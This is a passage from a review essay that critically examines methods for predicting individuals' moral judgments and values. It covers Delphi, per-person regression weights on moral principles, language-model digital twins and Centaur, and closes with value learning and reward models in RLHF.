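GPT-4o-mini's ratings shifted with the change in the last row but hardly moved with the others. Schröder and colleagues also found clear differences between human ratings and those of Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments. Some of their rewordings are strange enough that participants may have misread them or taken them as jokes, so the human averages are an imperfect standard. Even so, a model that gives shaving an elder the same rating as humiliating him is failing to distinguish very different acts. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and neither this study nor Grizzard's tested the leading models of 2026, which may handle such changes better.

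In Schröder and colleagues' data, individual ratings of the same act had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points on a nine-point scale across nine of the original acts. After the acts were reworded, this rose to about 2.2, so even a perfect prediction of the average would typically have missed an individual's rating by more than two points.

Correlations with individual ratings can still be high when the acts differ enough. The average ratings of the 144 acts in the three blocks have a standard deviation of 2.2. If people differ by 1.6 points on each act, a perfect model of the average would correlate at about 0.80 with individual ratings, and a model that correlates at 0.95 with the average would reach about 0.76. These are rough figures that combine two studies, but they show that a model can predict individual ratings well without any information about the people if the test includes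 both heroic and cruel acts.

Dillion and colleagues called their own result "just one anecdote" and wrote that a language model can act as only a single participant, because it tends to reduce many people's views to the most common one. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, ran into this problem when they tried to repeat 14 social-science studies with GPT-3.5 in place of people. They could not analyse six of them because separate runs of the model gave nearly identical answers to questions on which people disagree. Long and Laskowski (2024) replied to Dillion and colleagues in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, arguing that moral psychology cannot do without human subjects.

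### Delphi and the people behind its answers

Delphi predicts a verdict instead of a number. Researchers mostly from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in 2021 and later published the journal version of their paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million short situations labeled with moral judgments. For example, Delphi rates "killing a bear" and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong, but "killing a bear to save a child" as okay.

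The researchers built the 1.7 million examples by combining four existing collections, including Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories, and automatically generating variations, so the examples represent fewer than 1.7 million separate opinions. For instance, they used the judgment that it is kind to protect people's feelings to make another example, which states that it is rude to do so and gives the answer "no, it is kind".

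Delphi's verdicts matched crowdworkers' judgments on 92.8% of held-out examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi because it was trained on examples of the same kind and GPT-4 was given none. Giving the older GPT-3 some examples raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 82.8%, so part of the gap probably comes from having examples of the expected answers. Many of the cases also seem easy, since Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on a thousandth of the data.

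The 92.8% figure appears to come from 1,000 test examples, with three crowdworkers voting on whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible. This is more lenient than asking whether Delphi gave the answer a particular person would have given. Two people who disagree about whether to lend money to a brother may each find the other's answer plausible, in which case Delphi would get credit for either.

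When the Allen Institute put Delphi online in 2021, visitors quickly found absurd and offensive answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and visitors later had to accept terms before using it.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better answers would not solve the underlying problem. They write that a system like Delphi can at best reproduce the views its training data's contributors held at the time. Where the source collections give the annotators' backgrounds, these people were overwhelmingly white and American. Averaging many guesses about an ox's weight works because the ox has a true weight, but Talat and colleagues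 deny that morality has a correct answer of this kind. They give the example that most people in some parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma people, and a model trained on majority opinion could learn that prejudice.

They also reject the defence that Delphi only describes what people think. In their view, responding to a situation with "it's wrong" amounts to an instruction to users, whatever the developers intended. Users also have nobody to argue with, although societies have changed their moral views through argument.

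Jiang and colleagues accept part of this criticism in their journal article. They describe Delphi as a predictor of the judgments of US participants, most of whom were educated and white, and say it is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They also measured its prejudices by asking it about 8,000 statements, each saying that a particular group has a particular human right. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. Further training on crowdworkers' corrections to answers from the public website reduced the overall figure to 0.7%.

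But they defend the general approach, arguing that learning from many people's judgments of simple cases leaves less room for researchers to impose their own values than writing down principles would. They propose to correct shared prejudices by adding top-down principles, as the philosopher John Rawls recommended. They also cite research from several fields to argue that people agree on many moral matters.

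The reply is reasonable for cases on which people agree. When people disagree, Delphi still gives everyone the same verdict, so it mispredicts anyone who disagrees with that verdict. Adding Rawlsian principles may make the verdict fairer, but it can't make it a better prediction of what each person thinks.

### A separate equation for each person

In *Research Report*, Over and Greenberg tried to predict individual people's moral judgments. They did the study for Clearer Thinking, which publishes free tools for examining one's own judgments. They wrote 323 scenarios about acts that some people might consider immoral. Each of 359 participants in the United States rated about 130 of them on a slider from 0 (not at all immoral) to 5 (extremely immoral).

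Disagreement was common, and the ratings for many scenarios were widely spread. In 77% of the scenarios, at least one person chose 0 and at least one chose 5, but this is weaker evidence of disagreement than the full spread. Each scenario had about 144 ratings, so a few slips are enough to produce both extremes. If 1% of ratings were accidental zeros and another 1% accidental fives, about 58% of scenarios would contain both even if everyone held moderate views.

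To turn the scenarios into numbers, Over and Greenberg listed 38 moral principles, such as honesty, loyalty and respect for authority. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, scored how far each act violated each principle, usually from 0 to 10. When the two scores were close, the researchers used the average; otherwise, a person decided. The researchers tried to write prompts that kept the principles separate from general wrongness. In the prompt for abuse of power, for example, they told the models that poisoning a neighbour's pet should score 0 because the poisoner has no authority over the neighbour.

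They then fitted a separate regression to each participant's ratings:

rating = c + Σₖ wₖsₖ, with every wₖ above or equal to zero

Here sₖ is the act's score on principle k, wₖ is the person's weight on that principle, and c is a constant. The researchers ruled out negative weights because they did not believe anyone considers an act better for causing more suffering. Whenever the regression gave a principle a weight of zero or less, they removed that principle for that person and refitted the rest. Finally, they reduced the list to 15 principles by dropping those that were vague, added little accuracy or mattered to very few people.

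In one of the most divisive scenarios, a car hits and kills Poe's dog, and Poe then cooks and eats it. The example below uses invented scores and weights and omits the other 11 principles.

| Principle | Score | Weight for A | Adds for A | Weight for B | Adds for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity | 8 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Social taboos | 9 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Loyalty | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
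| Emotional pain | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Constant | | | 0.50 | | 0.50 |
| Predicted rating | | | 4.00 | | 1.05 |

The real ratings followed the same pattern. The average rating of Poe's act was 3.3 overall, 4.2 among the 45 people with positive weights on both impurity and social taboos, and 1.5 among the 15 people with zero weights on both. These differences may be slightly exaggerated, because a person's rating of this scenario could have helped determine their weights.

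The example also shows that an additive model can predict ratings beyond the end of the scale. A's equation gives 7.5 for an act with the maximum score on all four principles, but the scale stops at 5. Of all ratings, 18% were exactly 5 and 8% were exactly 0, so a curve that flattens near the ends of the scale, like the logistic choice rule, would probably fit better.

### How accurate the personal equations are

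The personal equations had a median R² of 0.47 and a mean of 0.38. For someone whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, an R² of 0.47 means a typical error of about 1.2 points.

Over and Greenberg say they kept some ratings back for testing, and they describe the equations as predicting cases outside the training data. The two R² figures therefore probably come from the held-out ratings, though they do not state this. The low mean is consistent with this reading, because R² on held-out answers can be negative, and a few people whose answers were predicted very poorly would pull the mean below the median. If the figures came from the ratings used for fitting, the median for new scenarios would be lower than 0.47. With 130 ratings and 8 to 15 weights per person, a standard correction reduces it to between 0.32 and 0.39.

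Over and Greenberg chose the principles using the same participants' data, partly by how much each principle improved the predictions, which could also inflate the figures. The effect is probably small. Everyone got the same 15 principles, so the choice was based on more than 46,000 ratings and could not adapt to chance variation in one person's answers. They also report that using all 38 principles would have made the predictions slightly more accurate. They could rule out this inflation by choosing the principles using half of the participants and scenarios and reporting the accuracy for the other half.

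A bigger problem is that Over and Greenberg don't report how well ratings can be predicted without knowing the person. Nearly everyone considers certain acts worse than others, and an equation with the same weights for everybody would capture much of that agreement. So would the baseline that Ahn and colleagues recommend, which predicts the average of other people's ratings of the same scenario. That average would be precise here, with about 143 other ratings of each scenario. Without either comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 0.47 comes from knowing the person. The corresponding correlation, about 0.68, also isn't comparable with the rough 0.76 for a model that gives everyone the same answer to Dillion and colleagues' scenarios. Those scenarios included good deeds as well as bad ones, which makes high correlations much easier to get.

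The noise ceiling is also unknown, because participants did not rate any scenario again on another day. Clearer Thinking's public tool tells users how well the 15 principles capture their judgments. Over and Greenberg acknowledge that a low score could mean that the person follows other principles or answers inconsistently. Asking each user to repeat ten scenarios a week later would help separate these explanations.

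The tool also uses less data than the study did, since it requires only 45 ratings. For someone whose equation has eight positive weights, estimation errors add roughly 7% to the variance of the prediction errors with 130 ratings and about 20% with 45. A hierarchical model, which Over and Greenberg did not use, would reduce this problem by pulling uncertain weights towards typical values.

More than half of participants had positive weights on eight principles or fewer, and nobody had more than 13. Over and Greenberg conclude that people often rely on different principles, but they note that a weight of zero does not prove that a person is indifferent to a principle. If acts that cause emotional pain usually harm vulnerable people too, the regression may give all the weight to one principle and none to the other. A few different ratings could reverse that result, which would change the description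 of the person's morality but hardly affect the predictions.

The regression also uses the same scores for every participant. Two people may both hate unfairness but disagree about whether an employer who promotes a friend is being unfair. The regression can represent this disagreement only by giving one of them a lower weight on unfairness, which distorts its predictions for other cases. Levine and colleagues' model of Hank and his neighbour had the same limitation, because it used one estimate of the neighbour's demands for everybody.

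### A separate text model for each person

A researcher can also train a model to predict one person's answers directly from the text, without the list of principles. In the 2026 conference paper *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, Deng, Wang and colleagues did this with 600 everyday dilemmas. Each of 200 participants answered yes or no to 300 of them, including ten attention checks with obvious answers.

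The researchers started with BERT, a small language model from 2018, and trained it on the answers of 120 participants to get a pooled model. Then they made a copy for each person and trained it further, mostly on that person's answers. On held-out answers from the same people, the individual models were 63.4% accurate and the pooled model 60.2%. The individual models did better on dilemmas that divided people and slightly worse on the rest. This is to be expected, since the pooled model already predicts the usual answer and a few hundred answers from one person also contain noise.

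Both accuracies are low, and Deng and colleagues give no majority baseline for either. If the typical participant says yes to 60% of dilemmas, a rule that always predicts yes would match the pooled model's accuracy. Some of the three-point gain could also come from learning how often each person says yes, rather than which considerations affect their answers. A simple check would be to compare against a rule that always predicts each person's more common answer.

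The researchers then used the models to find dilemmas that would divide particular people. For each pair of participants, they picked dilemmas on which the two individual models predicted opposite answers. The participants disagreed on 43% of these, compared with 37% of dilemmas chosen with a model that had no training on their answers. When they disagreed, their answers matched their own models' predictions 77% of the time, compared with 48% for the model without that training, which is about as good as guessing.

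The 77% is more impressive than the overall accuracy, because a pooled model could not predict which of two people will answer yes. But the two participants gave the same answer to 57% of the dilemmas that were supposed to divide them, and in each of those cases one model was right and the other wrong. Overall, the individual models were about 62% accurate on the selected dilemmas, close to their accuracy on the others.

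Differences in people's general tendency to say yes could explain much of this result too. If one person says yes to 70% of dilemmas and another to 40%, whatever the dilemmas are about, they will disagree on 54% of them, and the first person will say yes in 78% of those disagreements. A model given only these two percentages would predict the direction of disagreement as well as Deng and colleagues' models did.

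The experiment by Deng and colleagues made disagreement between two people more visible by choosing questions on which they already disagreed. It does not show that anyone answered a dilemma differently because of the models. Deng and colleagues call for guidelines against misuse and describe the experiment as manipulating people's moral choices, which is a stronger description than the results support.

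### When the wording changes the verdict

Researchers who use a language model to predict verdicts or score principles usually ask each question in only one form. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how much the form matters. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assigned fault to the writer, the other party, both or neither, or answered that they could not give a verdict.

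When the researchers repeated a question unchanged, the verdict changed in about 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view changed 24.3%. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. In a version that ended with him insisting he had done nothing wrong, three of the four switched to finding him at fault.

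The form of the question affected verdicts at least as much as the story did. Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. When the researchers gave the story with no instructions, the share of responses that blamed the writer fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. This comparison is less certain because another language model sorted the free-form replies into categories, and two human annotators agreed on the category only 66.1% of the time. They agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a reply blamed the writer.

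Together with Schröder and colleagues' rewordings, these results suggest that the models sometimes respond to the wrong differences between descriptions. GPT-4o-mini kept its rating when a changed letter changed the act from an insult to a shave, while the models in the Reddit study changed their verdicts even though the facts stayed the same. A change from first to third person might also affect human readers, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not show the altered stories to human judges. Moving the instructions seems less likely to change a fifth of people's verdicts.

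When the researchers altered the story, verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases. Verdicts that blamed nobody changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other party. People probably also disagree most about ambiguous cases, so a language model's verdict is likely to be least dependable in the cases where information about the individual would most improve a prediction.

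For a method like Over and Greenberg's, unstable scores would act as measurement error. If the score for impurity depends partly on how the prompt describes impurity, the equations will underestimate how much some people care about it and predict their ratings less accurately. Scoring every scenario with several differently worded prompts and averaging the results would remove some of this error without more answers from participants.

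## Language models that answer as a particular person

Over and Greenberg used language models only to score scenarios, then estimated each participant's priorities with a regression. Other researchers use the language model to predict each person's answers directly. They give it information about someone, such as an interview transcript or survey answers, and ask how that person would answer a new question. The result is a simulated respondent, often called a digital twin when it represents one real person.

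Only the text in the prompt distinguishes one simulated person from another, so people with identical descriptions get essentially the same predictions. This is common when the descriptions are demographic. For example, Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had a model judge workplace scenarios as a person from Germany of a stated age and gender, with an added clause about being a student. Thousands of people fit each of these descriptions, and they may disagree with one another.

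Fine-tuning changes the language model itself by training it further on many people's answers. The model learns how people tend to answer, and its prompt can still include information about an individual. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a project that fine-tuned two models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social-science experiments. The project measured how closely the distribution of the models' answers matched that of people's answers, which is a form of group-level fit.

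Language models learn a lot about what most people think, so they can predict a person's answers fairly accurately even without information about that person. Useful baselines for a personalized simulation are therefore the most common answer, a simulation based only on demographics, and an ordinary statistical model that uses the person's other answers.

### A thousand interviews and a retest

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) makes all three comparisons. The researchers' original study simulated about 1,000 people with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper updates that study with a 2026 model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations.

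Each of the 1,052 participants, all adults in the United States, spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. The interviews averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions and scored the simulations on the other 150. Where Park and colleagues report it, the table also shows accuracy on 30 questions about social and moral attitudes.

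| Prediction | All 150 questions | 30 social and moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 61% |
| Simulation from a short self-description | 59.7% | 59% |
| Simulation from survey answers | 69.3% | 68% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 65% |
| Simulation from survey and interview | 72.8% | 69% |
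| Boosted trees, from survey answers and demographics | 72.6% | |
| Fine-tuned model, from survey and interview | 75.2% | |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 79% |

Across all 150 questions, predictions that used both the survey and the interview were 12.4 percentage points more accurate than predictions from demographics alone, and 13.5 points more accurate than guessing each question's most common answer. Demographics, which included political party and ideology, improved on the most common answer by only about one point.

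The simulations compare less well with boosted trees, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained a separate set of trees for each question on data from about 840 other participants. The trees matched the best simulation without using the interviews and were 3.3 points more accurate than the simulation that used survey answers. The language model therefore made less use of a person's survey answers than a standard statistical method did.

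However, the trees have to learn from other people's answers to the question they predict. They were 69.8% accurate when they learned from 200 people's answers, about the same as the interview simulation. They were only 57.6% accurate with 25 people's answers, worse than always choosing the most common answer. A language model doesn't need these answers, so it can predict how someone will respond to a dilemma that nobody has answered yet. It can also make better use of an interview. When Park and colleagues converted the transcripts into numbers for the trees, the trees were 61.6% accurate, no better than with demographics.

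The researchers fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers and gave it each person's interview and survey answers. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. A version given only demographics reached 62.2% after the same kind of training, so learning how other people answered helped much more when the model also had detailed information about the individual.

Newer models predict answers more accurately, but the personal information adds about as much as before. With GPT-4o, predictions from the survey and interview together were 68.3% accurate, 12.1 points higher than predictions from demographics. With Opus 5.5, the difference was 12.4 points.

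The best Opus 5.5 simulation has a normalised accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.75 for predicting that everyone gives the most common answer. If 79.5% were the highest accuracy possible, the simulation would have achieved about 67% of the possible improvement over the most common answer. The true ceiling could be higher, because retest consistency understates how accurate a perfect model could be. On the 52 yes-or-no questions, participants repeated 88.4% of their answers, which implies a ceiling between about 88% and 94%. The best simulation reached 83.8% on these questions and the fine-tuned model 86.1%. Participants were more consistent over two weeks than earlier research on the survey's reliability would suggest, so remembering their first answers may have raised the retest figure somewhat.

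The simulations were least accurate for people who had not finished high school and people with household incomes under $10,000. These groups also changed their own answers the most when asked again, so part of their lower accuracy may be unavoidable.

### Facts are easier to predict than moral attitudes

The personal information helped less with moral questions than with factual ones. On the 35 questions about facts and behaviour, the survey and interview raised accuracy from 65% with demographics alone to 81%. People's own retest consistency was 85%, so the added information closed four fifths of the gap. On the 30 social and moral questions, it closed less than half of the gap. Cohen's κ, which is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement, shows a similar difference. It rose from 0.08 to 0.49 for facts, with a retest value of 0.63, and from 0.16 to 0.40 for moral and social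 attitudes, with a retest value of 0.62.

Compared with demographics, the interview alone improved accuracy on the moral and social questions by only about four points. People telling their life stories often mention their jobs and families, but they may never say what they think about assisted dying.

Survey answers were more useful here, partly because the survey contains groups of similar questions. For example, seven questions ask whether a woman should be able to have an abortion in different circumstances. The model predicted at most four answers per prompt, and the prompt left out only the person's replies to those questions, so it still included at least three of their other answers about abortion. This is a reasonable way to predict opinions about abortion, but it is easier than predicting a judgment about an unfamiliar story.

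Unstable opinions do not seem to explain the shortfall. The two-week retest correlation averaged 0.90 both for the questions about sex and abortion and for those about suicide. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 for sacrificial dilemmas after one week. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Park and colleagues estimated correlations between underlying opinions, which tend to be higher than correlations between answers. Even so, people probably have more settled views about abortion than about pushing a stranger off a bridge. Accuracy on the survey's moral questions may therefore be weak evidence of accuracy on dilemmas, which the study did not include.

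Personal information did not improve predictions of how people behaved. The best-informed simulation's average error in the five games was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for the demographic simulation and 0.28 for predicting the average choice in each game. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much money to give another, predicted and actual gifts correlated at only 0.13 across people. The retest correlation was 0.45, so people's generosity was moderately consistent, but the simulations could not identify who was generous. Lugrin and colleagues similarly found that people's judgments of selfishness predicted little about how selfishly they behaved.

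The participants also took part in five experiments, including one on how perceived intent affects judgments of harm. The effect was 0.41 standard deviations among real participants, 0.81 in the simulations based on surveys and interviews, and 2.52 in those based on demographics. Simulated people were too similar within each experimental group, and the difference between the groups was too large.

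### High accuracy and almost no correlation

A simulation can have a high normalised accuracy on a question without distinguishing between people. Suppose 100 people judge an act "wrong" or "acceptable" and answer the same question again two weeks later. A simulation predicts their first answers.

| First answer | People | Gave the same answer later | Model predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
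| Wrong | 94 | 91 | 92 |
| Acceptable | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 94 | 92 |

The model is right 92% of the time and people repeat 94% of their answers, so its normalised accuracy is 0.98. But it is no use for finding the six dissenters who said "acceptable". It missed all six and predicted "acceptable" for two people who said "wrong". Its predictions correlate at −0.04 with people's first answers, while people's own two answers correlate at 0.47.

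On some moral questions, the original GPT-4o simulations were accurate overall, but their predictions had almost no correlation with individual people's answers. On whether a police officer may hit someone for using obscene language, accuracy was 94% and normalised accuracy was 1.0, but the correlation was −0.01. On whether someone has a right to end their life after going bankrupt, accuracy was 75% and the correlation was 0.05. Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 79%, on whether abortion should be legal for any reason, but the correlation was 0.56. The model could distinguish supporters of abortion from opponents, but its predictions were almost unrelated to who would defend a bankrupt person's right to suicide.

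A correlation across one person's answers to different questions can also be misleading. Within each participant, the demographic simulation's choices in the five games correlated with the real choices at 0.56. Across participants within a game, the average correlation was only 0.04. The simulation could predict that people would give or send larger amounts in some games than in others, but that requires no knowledge of the individual.

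Scoring probabilities avoids some of these problems. For 200 participants, the researchers asked the model how likely each possible survey answer was, then calculated the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in the probabilities. The baseline gave every person the percentages from the whole sample. The model's score was 28% lower than the baseline's when it used the survey and interview, but only 3% lower when it used demographics. A model that used only the popularity of each answer could not improve on this baseline, so the 28% reduction is good evidence that the simulations captured something about individuals.

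### When the new questions are less like the old ones

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for building digital twins that contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. According to *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), researchers can use 500 questions as input and test their predictions on another 88, which cover 17 kinds of task.

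Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, used these data to build twins of people who then took part in 19 new studies, and compared the twins' answers with the people's on 164 outcomes. Twins given a person's full set of answers were modestly more accurate than a model given no personal information, but not significantly more accurate than a model given only demographics. The full answers did improve the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones, but it remained modest. On average, the twins' mean answer was 0.35 standard deviations away from the human mean, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. These results combine all kinds of questions, so they do not show how well the twins predict moral judgments.

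Park and colleagues found a much larger advantage over demographics, and they used Peng and colleagues' tests to examine it. When given only demographics, their simulations gave the same answer as a model with no personal information 75% of the time and matched the real person 61% of the time. When given the survey and interview, they agreed with that model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. When a simulation based on a person's own survey or interview differed from the demographic prediction, the simulation was right 59% to 64% of the time and the demographic prediction 24% to 27% of the time.

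The different results may depend on how closely the new questions resemble the information in the prompt. Park and colleagues' survey simulations predicted some answers from others in the same survey, while Peng and colleagues' twins answered questions from new studies. Personal information did not help in the economic games either, which supports this explanation because the games were unlike anything in the interview or survey. The studies also used different models, so similarity may not be the whole reason. If similarity matters, predicting a person's verdict on a new moral dilemma will require their answers to other dilemmas, not just a longer account of their life.

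*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* presents a method that aims to make better use of the answers in Twin-2K-500. It learns which of a person's earlier answers should influence a prediction, and in which direction. The test was about product prices and included no moral questions.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines whether predictions from twins would let researchers question fewer real people. When researchers are estimating an average, accurate predictions aren't enough, because the benefit depends on the correlation r between the predictions and people's answers. By a standard formula, predictions for a very large population can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most r². That limit is 25% for a correlation of 0.5, but less than 2% for the correlation of 0.13 found for gifts in the dictator game, so a researcher studying those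 gifts would still need almost as many real participants.

### Predicting values from other values

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024), Liwei Jiang (who led the work on Delphi), Sorensen and colleagues tested a more direct way to learn about a person's values. A language model read up to 200 statements that a person had endorsed and predicted which other statements they would choose. The statements came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about politics, religion, trust, ethics and other topics. The researchers rewrote 253 of its questions as statements such as "I feel very secure these days."

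The full data cover about 93,000 people. The test used 800 of them and three sets of 39 questions. In the "grouped" version, the model had to predict only the general direction of an answer, such as whether someone felt secure. In the "detailed" version, it had to distinguish degrees, such as "very secure" and "quite secure".

| Prediction | Grouped | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 45.4% | 27.9% |
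| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most similar people, from a sample of 1,600 | 70.4% | 54.4% |
| Most similar people, from everyone available | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Fine-tuned Llama model, 200 statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

Even when given 200 statements about a person's values, GPT-4o did worse at predicting that person's answers than a rule that always chose the most common answer. On detailed answers, it did worse with the statements than with demographics alone. Finding the most common answer requires data from other people, which GPT-4o didn't receive but a survey researcher would normally have.

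The simple "most similar people" method finds the respondents who share the most answers with the person and takes a majority vote among them. The best language model, a small version of Llama that the researchers fine-tuned on other people's answers, was about one point more accurate than this method when the method could search all respondents, and 4 to 6 points more accurate when both used data from 1,600 people. As in Park and colleagues' study, the language model performed best after learning from other people's answers to the same questions, and even then a conventional method was nearly as accurate.

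The questions about ethical values and norms were among the easiest. On the grouped version, GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose from 65.5% with no information about the person to 77.8% with 200 statements. Many people agree on some of these questions, such as whether accepting a bribe can be justified, so always guessing the most common answer could also score well. Jiang and colleagues' comparison with that rule covers all topics together, so it does not show how accurate the rule would be on the ethical questions alone. There is also no retest to show how consistently people endorse these statements.

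These scores come from 2024 models, and later models would probably do better. Park and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 suggests that accuracy could rise by several points without much change in how much personal information helps. Repeating Jiang and colleagues' test with a current model would show whether it can now predict answers more accurately, without fine-tuning, than always guessing the most common one.

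### Centaur and the participant's earlier choices

The language models in these studies start from a description of a person or from that person's stated opinions. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to predict what participants do in psychology experiments. The training data, Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, most of them on learning, memory or decision-making. Each record describes an experiment in words and lists one participant's choices in order, so Centaur can use earlier choices to predict the next one.

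The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 64%. Llama before fine-tuning averaged 0.58 (about 56%), and a collection of established psychological models averaged 0.56 (about 57%).

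This comparison favours Centaur because it could adapt to each person's earlier choices, while the psychological models were pooled models. The effect is clearest in an experiment where people chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The established model gave people's choices an average probability of about 52%, barely above chance, while Centaur's average was 65%. People differ greatly in patience, and a model that assumes everyone is equally patient misses those differences.

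For the payment experiment and a large set of choices between gambles, Binz and colleagues also had Centaur predict each choice without seeing the person's other choices. In both cases, Centaur's performance fell to about the level of the pooled models, so its advantage in these experiments came from the person's earlier choices and not from a better general model of choices about payments or gambles. The earlier choices also let it exceed the estimated noise ceiling, which did not account for patterns in the order of people's answers.

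A fairer comparison for Centaur is a psychological model with separate parameters for each participant. Binz and colleagues fitted such models to people's choices between products, after using Centaur to find weaknesses in an existing explanation. The improved model combined two simple strategies and matched Centaur, with an AIC of 71.7 compared with Centaur's 72.5. This suggests that individual parameters can remove much of Centaur's advantage when researchers have found the right form for the model.

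There is little evidence on moral choices. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on one moral decision-making task outside its training data and report that it captured people's behaviour well. They give the scores only in a graph and do not compare them with the scores from predicting the most common answer or from models of individual participants. Schröder and colleagues found that Centaur's ratings of everyday acts differed from people's, which is another reason for caution. Psych-101 also contains little information about the participants, such as their age or personality, but Binz and colleagues hope to add more in a later version.

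Critics have mostly questioned whether Centaur explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data no human produced. This is a serious objection to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but not to using it for prediction.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a possibility that matters more for prediction, that Centaur has learned patterns that hold only in its training experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) provides some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. It trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the prompts, such as the instructions, the feedback or the earlier choices. The models relied on different information in different tasks,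 which is hard to explain if they had learned only crude shortcuts. Larger models did not fit Psych-101 better, but they did better on experiments outside it. A good score on familiar experiments is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will predict choices in an unfamiliar moral dilemma.

A Templeton-funded project comes closer to testing such predictions by recording people's journals, values and choices in dilemmas. The journals could show why someone cares about a promise or a parent, which survey answers rarely do. But the person's earlier choices may already contain most of the information useful for prediction. Researchers could test this by comparing a simulation given the journals and the earlier choices with a regression given only the choices.

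## What can be learned about values from inconsistent answers

A model that perfectly predicted a person's answers would also reproduce their mistakes. Value learning has a different aim, because an AI system that acts for someone should follow what that person values. An answer can be poor evidence of those values if the person misread the question, reacted to its wording or would take the answer back on reflection.

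### From answers back to values

In value learning, the researcher assumes a rule for how values produce answers, usually the logistic choice rule, and then finds the values that make the observed answers most probable. If someone chooses A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the logistic rule puts A's utility about 1 higher than B's.

Developers of AI chatbots use this method on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and a program called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains that the usual reward model assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, which the kidney researchers also used. Most of these comparisons concern the quality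 of a response rather than right and wrong, but inconsistent answers cause the same statistical problems in both cases.

Random slips are the easier kind of inconsistency to deal with. Suppose someone prefers B but chooses A by mistake 20% of the time. A researcher who sees one answer will be wrong about the preference 20% of the time. Taking the majority of five answers reduces this to about 6%, and taking the majority of 25 reduces it to less than one in 2,000. The slips still make one answer in five unpredictable, but they don't stop the researcher from learning what the person prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that a reward model trained on unlimited data ranks options by their average utility if the noise is independent and equally distributed for every option, and not too unusual in shape.

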